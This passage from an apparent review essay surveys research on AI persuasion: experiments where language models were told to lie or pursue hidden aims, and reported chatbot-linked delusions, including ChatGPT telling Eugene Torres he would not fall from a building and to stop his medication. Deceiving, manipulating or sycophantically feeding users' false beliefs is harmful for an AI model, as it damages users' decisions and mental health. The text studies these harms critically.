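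This supports the idea that people recover quickly from persuasion. But an election or referendum can take place within a month, so an effect that fades afterwards could still decide one. People may also have forgotten what they heard without seeing through any of it, as with election campaigns. Human persuaders' effects faded at least as fast.

The 1.9-point effect that remained is larger than the immediate effect of the average presidential advertisement in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments, which was about 1.25 points. The comparison is rough because opinions about policies are easier to change than opinions about presidential candidates, and the true figure for the AI could be as low as 0.4. The AI's figure is also for a single conversation, while people who use chatbots may have hundreds in ten months. No one has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up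 or whether people grow harder to persuade.

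## AI advisers that are wrong or have hidden aims

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, the AI argued about policies on which reasonable people disagree, so participants who changed sides had not necessarily made a mistake. Manipulation is easier to recognise when the question has a right answer or the AI hides its aim. Three research teams have tested advisers of these kinds, and one studied in some detail which participants resisted.

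### An adviser with a bad record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to discount an adviser that keeps misleading them. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a floating canoe drops a rock into the pool. (It falls.) In the first two experiments, participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

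Participants then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to defend and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might be wrong.

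In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the three advisers did about equally well, persuading 90%, 88% and 89%. The rates are high partly because unsure people change their answers easily. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

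The third experiment made persuasion harder. For each of 420 students, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | One-line message, with feedback | One-line message, no feedback |
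|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Only about 3% would have switched by chance. Each figure comes from roughly 50 students, so the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser. But without feedback, being wrong four times in a row did not detectably reduce the adviser's influence. Almost half of the students who talked to it gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Far fewer switched after the one-line message, so most of the effect came from the conversation and not from simple deference to a machine.

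### Checking the claim but not the adviser

Students caught some of the bad arguments. On the first four questions of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the adviser and received no feedback came to agree with it 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But the bad arguments did not make them trust the adviser less on the fifth question. In terms of Sperber's theory of epistemic vigilance, they checked the content with some success but did not use what they found to judge the source.

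How well people checked depended on how sure they were. Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth gave the AI almost no advantage when participants were 50% confident in their own answer, but an advantage of about 17 percentage points when they were 90% confident. Confidence protected people who were right much more than people who were wrong. This supports the resistance assumption for subjects people know well, but people tend to consult an adviser about subjects they don't know well. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

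The fourth experiment compared the AI, now GPT-5, with human advisers. The participants were American adults with an average age of 37. All the decision-makers received feedback, and they ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew no more than the people they advised, so the experiment did not test superhuman persuasion.

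The study does suggest that AI may be better than humans at defending falsehoods. On the last question, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued against it, while the AI persuaded 78% and 63%. Humans did worst, at 26%, when defending a false answer they had earlier rejected themselves. The difference between humans and AI could still be due to chance. If it is real, people who talk to an AI lose a protection they have against human liars, who often argue badly for things they don't believe.

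People can also notice that an adviser is unreliable without realising that it is working against them. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most took its advice on the last question. They thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

### Who resisted the wrong adviser

The students in the first three experiments, whose average age was about 21, also completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, the questionnaire that only weakly predicted who fell for fraud. Within any single experiment, it also did little to predict who followed the adviser. When Jones and colleagues combined the three experiments, students who scored one standard deviation above average were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt the adviser's answer.

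Most of that link came from one of the scale's ten traits, need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Each one-standard-deviation increase in this trait reduced persuasion by 3.9 percentage points. After a correction for testing ten traits, this result narrowly missed statistical significance, but a similar result for changes in confidence remained significant. Students who liked advertising more and those less inclined to think ahead also seemed slightly easier to persuade, but neither link was significant after the correction.

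Participants who rated themselves more knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions on that subject correctly, but the adviser persuaded them no less often than it persuaded others, and slightly more often in probability. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence of how professional physicists would fare.

These differences are too small to identify a vulnerable minority. If need for cognition follows a bell curve, the 5% of students with the least of it are about two standard deviations below average, and the adviser would persuade them about 8 percentage points more often than it would the average student. Circumstances mattered more than this trait. In the third experiment, feedback cut the always-wrong adviser's success by 27 points.

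But students at one university are more alike than adults in general, and a trait that varies little within a sample can't explain much. Need for cognition might matter more in the whole population. The researchers also did not report on mental illness or recent crises.

### Covert goals in policy, finance and health

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues covered a wider range of people and subjects. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, a choice between two invented investment funds or a choice between two invented health supplements. The model had a covert goal of moving them towards one side.

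The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They gave another version the goal but no tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison is with one-sided reading material rather than with no persuasion at all. The table shows the share of participants who switched sides, among those who began on the side opposite the goal.

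| Subject | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The AI had the largest advantage over the cards in finance and the smallest in health, where only the manipulative version beat them. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about supplements, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements, so comparing the AI with them may understate its effect.

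The AI changed people's behaviour less than their beliefs. About 40% of the people who discussed a policy with the AI agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. In finance, about 61% invested some of a bonus payment after talking to the AI, compared with 52% after reading the cards. The money went into whichever portfolio they finally chose, so the difference shows confidence in their decision more than obedience to the AI. The AI had no reliable effect on donations to policy campaigns, requests for professional advice or spending on supplements.

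Outcomes for Indian participants also differed from those for British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, for example, Indians were less likely to become more certain of their initial view but more likely to sign, pay or ask for advice. However, these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who only read the cards, so they don't show that the AI was more persuasive in one country than in another. The policies also varied by country, and the funds were different for Indian participants.

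### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

An AI system checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% from the other version. Yet the two versions persuaded people on policies about equally often.

One reason may be that some tactics backfire. Participants were less likely to shift toward the position the model was promoting when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on institutions such as the news media. A simple count of tactics combines these opposing tendencies.

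The causation behind these correlations may also run in the other direction, since a model may appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting. Jones and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by analyzing only the adviser's first message. When it contained flattery, the odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high, even after they adjusted for what the participant had written first. But they did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

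A third possibility is that measurement error may have obscured a real relationship. The AI judge was right about 95% of clear cases but only 57% of a set that deliberately included difficult ones.

Manipulative tactics may also add little to a one-sided case that is already full of claims, since claim density explained most of the differences between persuaders in the contests with human experts. If so, counting manipulative phrases would be a poor way to test whether an AI is safe.

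### Hidden aims in purchases and personal problems

An earlier study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested more directly whether healthy adults can resist manipulation, because the researchers excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions or were undergoing treatment. They asked the remaining 233 participants to imagine making three decisions. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle a personal problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

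Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. When the options were products, the harmful ones were one that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees. Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o and rated the options again. The neutral version tried to help. The second had a hidden aim of steering the participant towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. All three had the participant's personality scores.

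| Change after the conversation | Neutral AI | AI with a hidden aim | AI with a hidden aim and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the neutral AI and 62.3% for the AI with a hidden aim. Either way, a hidden aim raised the share of harmful changes by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision. If this effect came only from vulnerable people, they would have to make up nearly a third of the sample, even though the researchers had already excluded people with known health conditions.

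Individual traits explained little. People with lower self-esteem made somewhat more harmful changes in their purchases. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more may have done so too, but these results were not statistically significant. The strategies didn't make the AI clearly more successful, but they may have made it easier to suspect. Of the participants who discussed purchases with the third version, 29% mentioned signs of a hidden agenda without being asked about motives, compared with 13% for the second and none for the neutral one. When discussing personal problems, fewer than 10% noticed anything in either version, and most people called both versions helpful.

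Like the DeepMind results, this is a problem for rules that focus on techniques. A seller could give a shopping assistant a hidden preference without instructing it to manipulate anyone, and it might do as much harm as an assistant given a list of manipulative techniques. How the EU's AI Act applies to such an assistant may depend largely on whether authorities treat a concealed aim as deception in itself.

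The experiment probably exaggerates how often people would give in when a decision was their own. The products had no brand names or outside reviews, the personal problems belonged to an imaginary user, and nobody lost money. Even with the neutral AI, participants made harmful changes in more than a quarter of the purchase decisions, so many may not have cared much which option they chose. The researchers also decided which ways of coping counted as harmful, and some people might reasonably disagree about, say, venting feelings.

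### Training people to resist

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a 15-minute tutorial could help people resist being steered by AI. About half of the 274 American adults in the study took the tutorial, in which they played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and then chose between replies according to a score. The exercises included examples of manipulation and of persuasive messages. The other participants watched a video about the history of AI.

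Everyone then talked to an AI persuader. It asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money without giving a specific cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones. The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%, though the true reduction could plausibly be from 4% to 65%. In the control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the AI that gave no specific cause. A 42% reduction in the odds would lower that to about 22%.

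The control group's figure is some evidence of resistance. OpenAI designed the same task to test whether one AI could get money from another, and reported success rates of up to 57%. Humans were harder to persuade than the AIs, although the human participants knew they would not pay real money.

The tutorial also made people less likely to donate to the charity or choose the promoted hotel. Training that makes people resist everything would protect them from fraudsters but also lead them to reject good advice. By contrast, Sagarin and Cialdini taught people in their advertising experiments to tell proper uses of authority from improper ones. However, Fan and colleagues found that participants who took the tutorial rated the hotel recommendations as more truthful, so it may not have made them suspicious of everything.

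It is unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted, and trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. An ordinary course about AI might therefore not have the same effect. The persuasion tasks also came soon after the tutorial, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts long enough to protect people from real fraud.

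### What feedback can and can't do

The evidence is stronger for feedback than for the tutorial. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback cut the always-wrong adviser's success from 48% to 21% without any training. But participants received this feedback immediately after each decision, from a source they had good reason to trust, and it left no doubt about who was right.

Some users of AI get feedback almost as good, such as programmers, who soon find out whether their code runs. But someone who takes advice about a pension may wait twenty years for the result and still be unable to tell bad advice from bad luck. Someone who follows an AI's advice to end a friendship never sees what would have happened otherwise. The students without feedback are probably a better guide to how people make these decisions, although they had nothing to gain from a correct answer and might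 have thought harder if they had.

Feedback can also make a deceptive adviser more dangerous. Students whose feedback showed that an adviser had been right four times in a row followed it 67% of the time when it then argued for a falsehood. Students whose adviser had the same record but who received no feedback followed it 38% of the time. With about 50 students in each group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback exposes an adviser that is often wrong, but an adviser with a hidden aim could be right about everything its users can check and mislead them only about things they can't.

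## Delusions after long conversations with chatbots

Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described people who developed strange beliefs after talking to ordinary chatbots for days or weeks. Nobody had instructed these chatbots to mislead them, whereas in the experiments with misleading advisers, researchers gave the AI an aim and a few minutes with each participant. AI-associated delusions are fixed false beliefs that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. These cases are the best evidence that severe harm falls mainly on a vulnerable minority, people who have a mental illness or are beginning to develop one.

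Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions, hallucinations or both. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) object that the popular label "AI psychosis" covers both people whose existing illness got worse and people who became ill for the first time. Most of the professionals who answered a Society of Digital Psychiatry survey rejected "AI psychosis" as a separate diagnosis (*The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, JMIR Publications).

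*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) lists four conditions that can't be reliably distinguished in published reports: a psychotic illness that takes AI as its theme, a psychosis brought on by stress involving AI, a mood disorder such as mania with delusions about AI, and a strongly held false belief without psychosis. A healthy person misled by a chatbot would fit the last description, so a label that covers all four hides the cases that matter most for testing whether healthy adults can resist manipulation.

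### From practical questions to fixed beliefs

In the typical case described in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), a person starts by using a chatbot for work, study or entertainment. They find it helpful, come to trust it, and move on to personal or philosophical subjects. They share ideas they might not tell a friend, and the chatbot agrees with those ideas and adds to them. The conversations grow longer, often cutting into the person's sleep, until one theme takes up most of their attention.

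Tong and colleagues identify four common themes in the delusions: a mission to save the world, a conscious or godlike AI, a romance with the chatbot, and persecution. Hallucinations are much rarer than delusions in these accounts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm collected through a survey and found delusions in 102. In 47 of those 102, the person believed the AI was conscious.

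### Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it in May 2025 about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) reports that ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake others. Within a week he was talking to it for up to 16 hours a day and believed he had to free his mind from a false universe. When he asked whether he could fly from the top of a 19-storey building if he believed it completely, ChatGPT replied that he would not fall.

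Torres became suspicious when ChatGPT's suggestions for raising $20 failed. When he challenged it, it replied that it had manipulated him and 12 other people. It then told him his new mission was to expose the deception, and he believed that too. When the article appeared, he thought he was corresponding with a sentient AI.

Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality. That is a narrower claim than saying he was mentally healthy, since he was taking medication for anxiety. He had also just been through a difficult breakup and was using ketamine, an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from reality. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected that the article gave plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Gruber is right that the article can't establish the cause. But ChatGPT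 had told Torres to take more ketamine, stop his anti-anxiety medication and see less of his friends and family, and he did, so some of the other possible causes were partly results of the conversation.

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, also reported no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reproduces an investigation by The New York Times, which obtained his whole conversation with ChatGPT. Brooks began by asking about pi after his son showed him a video. When he shared some thoughts about physics, ChatGPT called them "incredibly insightful". Over 21 days and 300 hours, it convinced him that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He sent warnings to government agencies and computer security experts.

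Brooks had not finished high school and found all this hard to believe. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He finally described his discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero, and he soon stopped believing it. Brooks later told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards and was in therapy.

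Gemini may have succeeded only because the story was new to it. When the journalists gave versions of Gemini and Claude an excerpt from the middle of the conversation, both continued it much as ChatGPT had, affirming the supposed breakthrough.

The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. Brooks kept looking for conflicting evidence and gave up his belief soon after he found some. He was vigilant, but he put most of his questions to ChatGPT, the source he doubted. His closest friend and several others were also drawn into the story, although they hadn't spent 300 hours with ChatGPT. This suggests the story was plausible to people in a more ordinary state of mind, at least when it came from someone they trusted.

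Brooks may still have been ill. He was skipping meals, sleeping little and using more cannabis than usual, which can cause psychosis. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the conversation, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

### Mirroring, personalisation and sycophancy

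*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) proposes that three features of chatbots combine to strengthen delusions. The first is mirroring, in which a chatbot picks up the user's vocabulary and style, making it seem to think the way the user does. Mirroring affects only the form of the replies, so it could happen even if the chatbot disagreed with everything the user said.

Personalisation affects the content of these delusions. The chatbot builds on the user's history and ideas, and can produce new material as long as the user keeps asking. In one case that Augustin and colleagues cite, a man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. It claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend and intelligence agencies, which a friend humouring him would have had to invent.

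Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate whatever its user says. It arises partly because chatbots are trained on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that flatter them. A friend who hears a strange idea will usually question it, get bored or change the subject, but a sycophantic chatbot does none of these. The user can end up with nobody who disagrees with him, as in a cult. A mathematical model of sycophancy suggests that even perfect reasoning might not protect him from delusion.

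The three features could reinforce each other. For example, a user suggests that he has a special gift, the chatbot agrees in his own words and adds details from his life, and he returns with a bolder claim. Augustin and colleagues call this an "amplification spiral" and present it as a hypothesis.

The best direct evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 users. Augustin and colleagues report that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic and that more than 45% of all messages contained delusional content. Conversations also tended to continue after the chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. But the study covers only conversations that had already gone wrong. If chatbots are nearly as sycophantic with people who stay well, sycophancy alone can't explain who becomes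 deluded.

### Psychiatric records at Vanderbilt

Flathers, Roux and Torous (2026) distinguish four roles a chatbot may play in psychosis, and several researchers have adopted their classification. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) uses it to classify patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

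| Role | What the chatbot does | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 |
| Coauthor | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| None of these | – | 1 |

The researchers started with the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. They searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. After reading the notes, they were left with 73 people. In 28 cases, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI in harmless ways, such as looking up recipes.

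Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 harmless users (18%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But the first-episode patients were not necessarily healthy beforehand. Of the 28 patients, 24 had received outpatient treatment before, including at least 13 of the 17 in their first episode.

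At first sight, these numbers strongly support the resistance assumption. Only three of the 28 patients had been healthy before, and the 28 were 0.013% of everyone in the records.

However, the study's design made this result almost inevitable. A healthy person would be included only if they sought mental health care at Vanderbilt, were diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and a clinician recorded their AI use. Brooks probably wouldn't have qualified, since his therapist didn't think he was psychotic. The study also didn't count how many healthy people in the region used chatbots heavily, so it can't show how often chatbots harm healthy users or how much greater the risk is for people with a mental illness.

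Earlier outpatient treatment was common among the patients whose psychosis had worsened (86%), but this means little because most people in a sample of psychiatric patients have been treated before. The rate was about as high among the patients whose chatbot use was harmless (94%) and those with delusions about AI (79%).

The four roles are also hard to separate. The researchers assigned each patient to a single role, but Brooks's case, for example, could count as both catalyst and coauthor. They may have found no coauthors partly because they read doctors' notes instead of the conversations, where a shared story would appear. With so few cases, the true share of catalysts among similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 28%.

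### Other records and reports

Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 whose use of a chatbot seemed to have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases, and other cases involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as understanding their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

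In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says it found only a small share of the cases because it could detect only those that staff had described in the health records. He also stresses that the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm. Everyone in it was already a psychiatric patient, so it can't show how chatbots affect healthy people.

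The people harmed look very different in the survey of 185 reports. Only 32.4% of the reports mentioned a previous mental illness, which is close to the share of the general population who have a mental disorder at some time in their lives (about 29%). This survey alone would suggest that a history of mental illness makes little difference. But 5.9% of the reports mentioned an earlier psychosis, which is probably well above the rate in the general population.

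Neither the survey nor the hospital records are a fair sample. People who respond to a survey about chatbot harm may not mention an earlier illness, and people who blame the technology may be more likely to respond. Psychiatric records leave out people who never saw a psychiatrist. In *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, a Vanderbilt psychologist describes seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of them had no history of mental illness. Such reports show that cases without a known history exist, but not how common they are.

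### More than half a million users a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this came to

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

Shah and Morrin (2026) give the same figure in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. Bergson and colleagues think their rate of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but the two rates measure different things. Bergson and colleagues counted patients with a diagnosis over more than three years, whereas OpenAI counted users with possible signs in a single week.

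The 560,000 are users who showed signs of psychosis, whatever the cause. Schizophrenia alone affects about 1% of the population, so if ChatGPT's users were typical, about eight million of them would have had it. Many people with schizophrenia have no obvious symptoms in a particular week, and others wouldn't mention them to a chatbot. Even so, OpenAI would have found some users with signs of psychosis if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health. To show that ChatGPT did harm, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots, measuring the rate in both groups the same way.

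Some of the 560,000 may not have been ill. OpenAI acknowledges that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 400,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system detected 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, or about 240,000 people, the total would be 560,000, and more than two in five of those flagged would be false alarms.

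The figure could also miss people like Brooks, because someone who calmly discusses a false discovery with a chatbot may look like any other enthusiastic amateur. OpenAI says its classification is meant to cover isolated delusions too, but it began with psychosis and mania, and the 0.07% figure covers only those.

### Hidden predisposition or enough exposure

One interpretation of the evidence is that chatbots merely expose an existing predisposition to delusions. Delusions have long involved the technology of their time. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that patients in different decades have believed they were receiving special messages from radio, television and the internet. Someone who would once have heard a message in a broadcast may now find one in a chatbot's replies.

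Some cases must also be coincidences. If, for illustration, one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, 160,000 of 800 million users would have one even if chatbots had no effect. Many of these people would have no psychiatric history, and some would have been using a chatbot heavily because they were becoming ill. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider this reverse causation plausible.

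Shah and Morrin's case shows how hard it is to identify a cause even with medical records. Their patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total, while ChatGPT told him he was having a spiritual awakening. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his psychosis. But ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the medication. A chatbot can therefore make an illness worse or harder to treat even if it didn't cause it.

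The opposite reading is that enough exposure to chatbots can create delusions in anyone. Brooks and Torres are the obvious examples. Olisaeloka and colleagues also describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, but she was short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants. According to Augustin and colleagues, she relapsed when she went back to the chatbot. She had also stopped taking antipsychotics, which makes the relapse weaker evidence that the chatbot was responsible.

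If chatbots could quickly cause delusions in anyone, there should be far more cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a survey in which 24% of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. Augustin and colleagues also report an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. But hardly any of these conversations can have been as intensive as 300 hours in three weeks. Nobody knows how many people talk to chatbots that intensively and remain well, so the claim about "enough exposure" is still untested.

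In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This comparison doesn't show whether heavy use harmed them or whether people who were already struggling used it more.

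OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy, in May 2024. Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases (86%) after that date, although only about 57% of the study period came after it. This timing suggests that GPT-4o may have contributed to the cases, but chatbots were also becoming more popular, and doctors were becoming more likely to ask about them.

The two readings predict different trends in the number of people who develop psychosis each year. If chatbots only supply new themes for illnesses that would have occurred anyway, that number should not change. If chatbots create delusions, it should rise, especially among people who had talked to them for many hours before any symptoms appeared. A third possibility is that some people have a predisposition that would never have led to illness without the chatbot. The harm would then be concentrated in a vulnerable minority,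 but the chatbot would still be a cause of it.

### Vulnerability diagnosed afterwards

The idea of a hidden predisposition can easily become circular, as can the category of credulous consumers in EU law. Suppose someone with no psychiatric history becomes deluded after weeks of talking to a chatbot, and a doctor concludes from the delusion that he was already vulnerable. If doctors interpret every case this way, no case can refute the claim that only vulnerable people are at risk. The claim is also useless for prevention, because nobody can identify vulnerable people until they are harmed.

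Vasan saw signs of mania in Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, including the long hours, the missed sleep and the grand ideas about inventions. All of these developed while ChatGPT was encouraging him, so they are evidence that he was unwell in May 2025, but not that he was already unwell in April. Vasan herself said that "no one is free from risk here".

Claims that someone who developed delusions had "no history of mental illness" often rest on what that person or a relative told a journalist. Even when such a claim is true, it doesn't prove that the person was healthy, because everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode.

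Researchers have suggested several risk factors for AI-associated delusions, including isolation, lack of sleep, drug use, a family history of psychosis and a tendency to treat the chatbot as a god. These factors don't clearly separate vulnerable people from healthy ones. A family history predates chatbot use, but lack of sleep may result from it, and treating the chatbot as a god is arguably part of the delusion. Most healthy adults will also experience isolation, stress or poor sleep at some time.

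To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to define vulnerability in advance, measure it before people start using a chatbot heavily, and then follow both vulnerable and non-vulnerable people. They could compare what share of each group became deluded after the same number of hours. Researchers could follow people who choose on their own to use chatbots heavily, since randomly assigning people to 300 hours of flattery would be unethical.

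### Flattering advice and attachment in ordinary users

Severe delusions are rare, but chatbots can also affect ordinary users in milder ways that experiments can measure. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that advice from a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a personal conflict than advice from a less flattering one did. The sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain the effect.

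People can stop taking a flatterer's advice if they notice the harm, but these participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore make the models more harmful while also making its customers happier.

The researchers concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible, not just vulnerable or technologically naive people. The results support a weaker claim, that the effect appeared across a broad population. As with political advertising, a few people who changed a lot could account for much of the average effect. Participants' willingness to repair a conflict also doesn't show what they did later, and some may have apologised to the other person a day later.

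*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment by the UK AI Security Institute on attachment to AI. Researchers altered the internal workings of a language model to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Gausen reports that 3,500 people took part. They came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. Emotional conversations improved mood immediately but had no lasting psychological or social benefit.

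People became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, perhaps because an excessively affectionate one seemed false. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, and they reported much more distress at the separation than those who didn't. But some may have said goodbye out of politeness, and on average participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the aloof ones.

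The amount of exposure seemed to matter. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later, but distress at separation grew with repeated use. Participants who felt more distress were also more likely to say they would seek an AI's company in future, especially if they had talked to a relationship-seeking version. This could lead to a cycle of increasing use, but the link is a correlation, and people who already wanted company might have scored higher on both measures.

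Strong attachment seems uncommon among users as a whole. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or roughly 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, about twice its figure for psychosis and mania.

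## Whether a perfectly rational listener can be misled

It is hard to tell whether people who became deluded while using a chatbot were healthy beforehand. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a mathematical model of a listener who has no illness, fatigue or bias and who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. If a persuader can make even her certain of something false, sound reasoning is not enough to protect healthy adults.

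### Bayes' rule

Such a listener is called Bayesian, after Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A 25% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 3. When new evidence arrives, the listener calculates

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false turns odds of 1 to 3 into even odds, or 50%. When the evidence is something a person said, its probability depends partly on how that person decides what to say. A listener can therefore do the arithmetic perfectly and still be misled if she misjudges the speaker.

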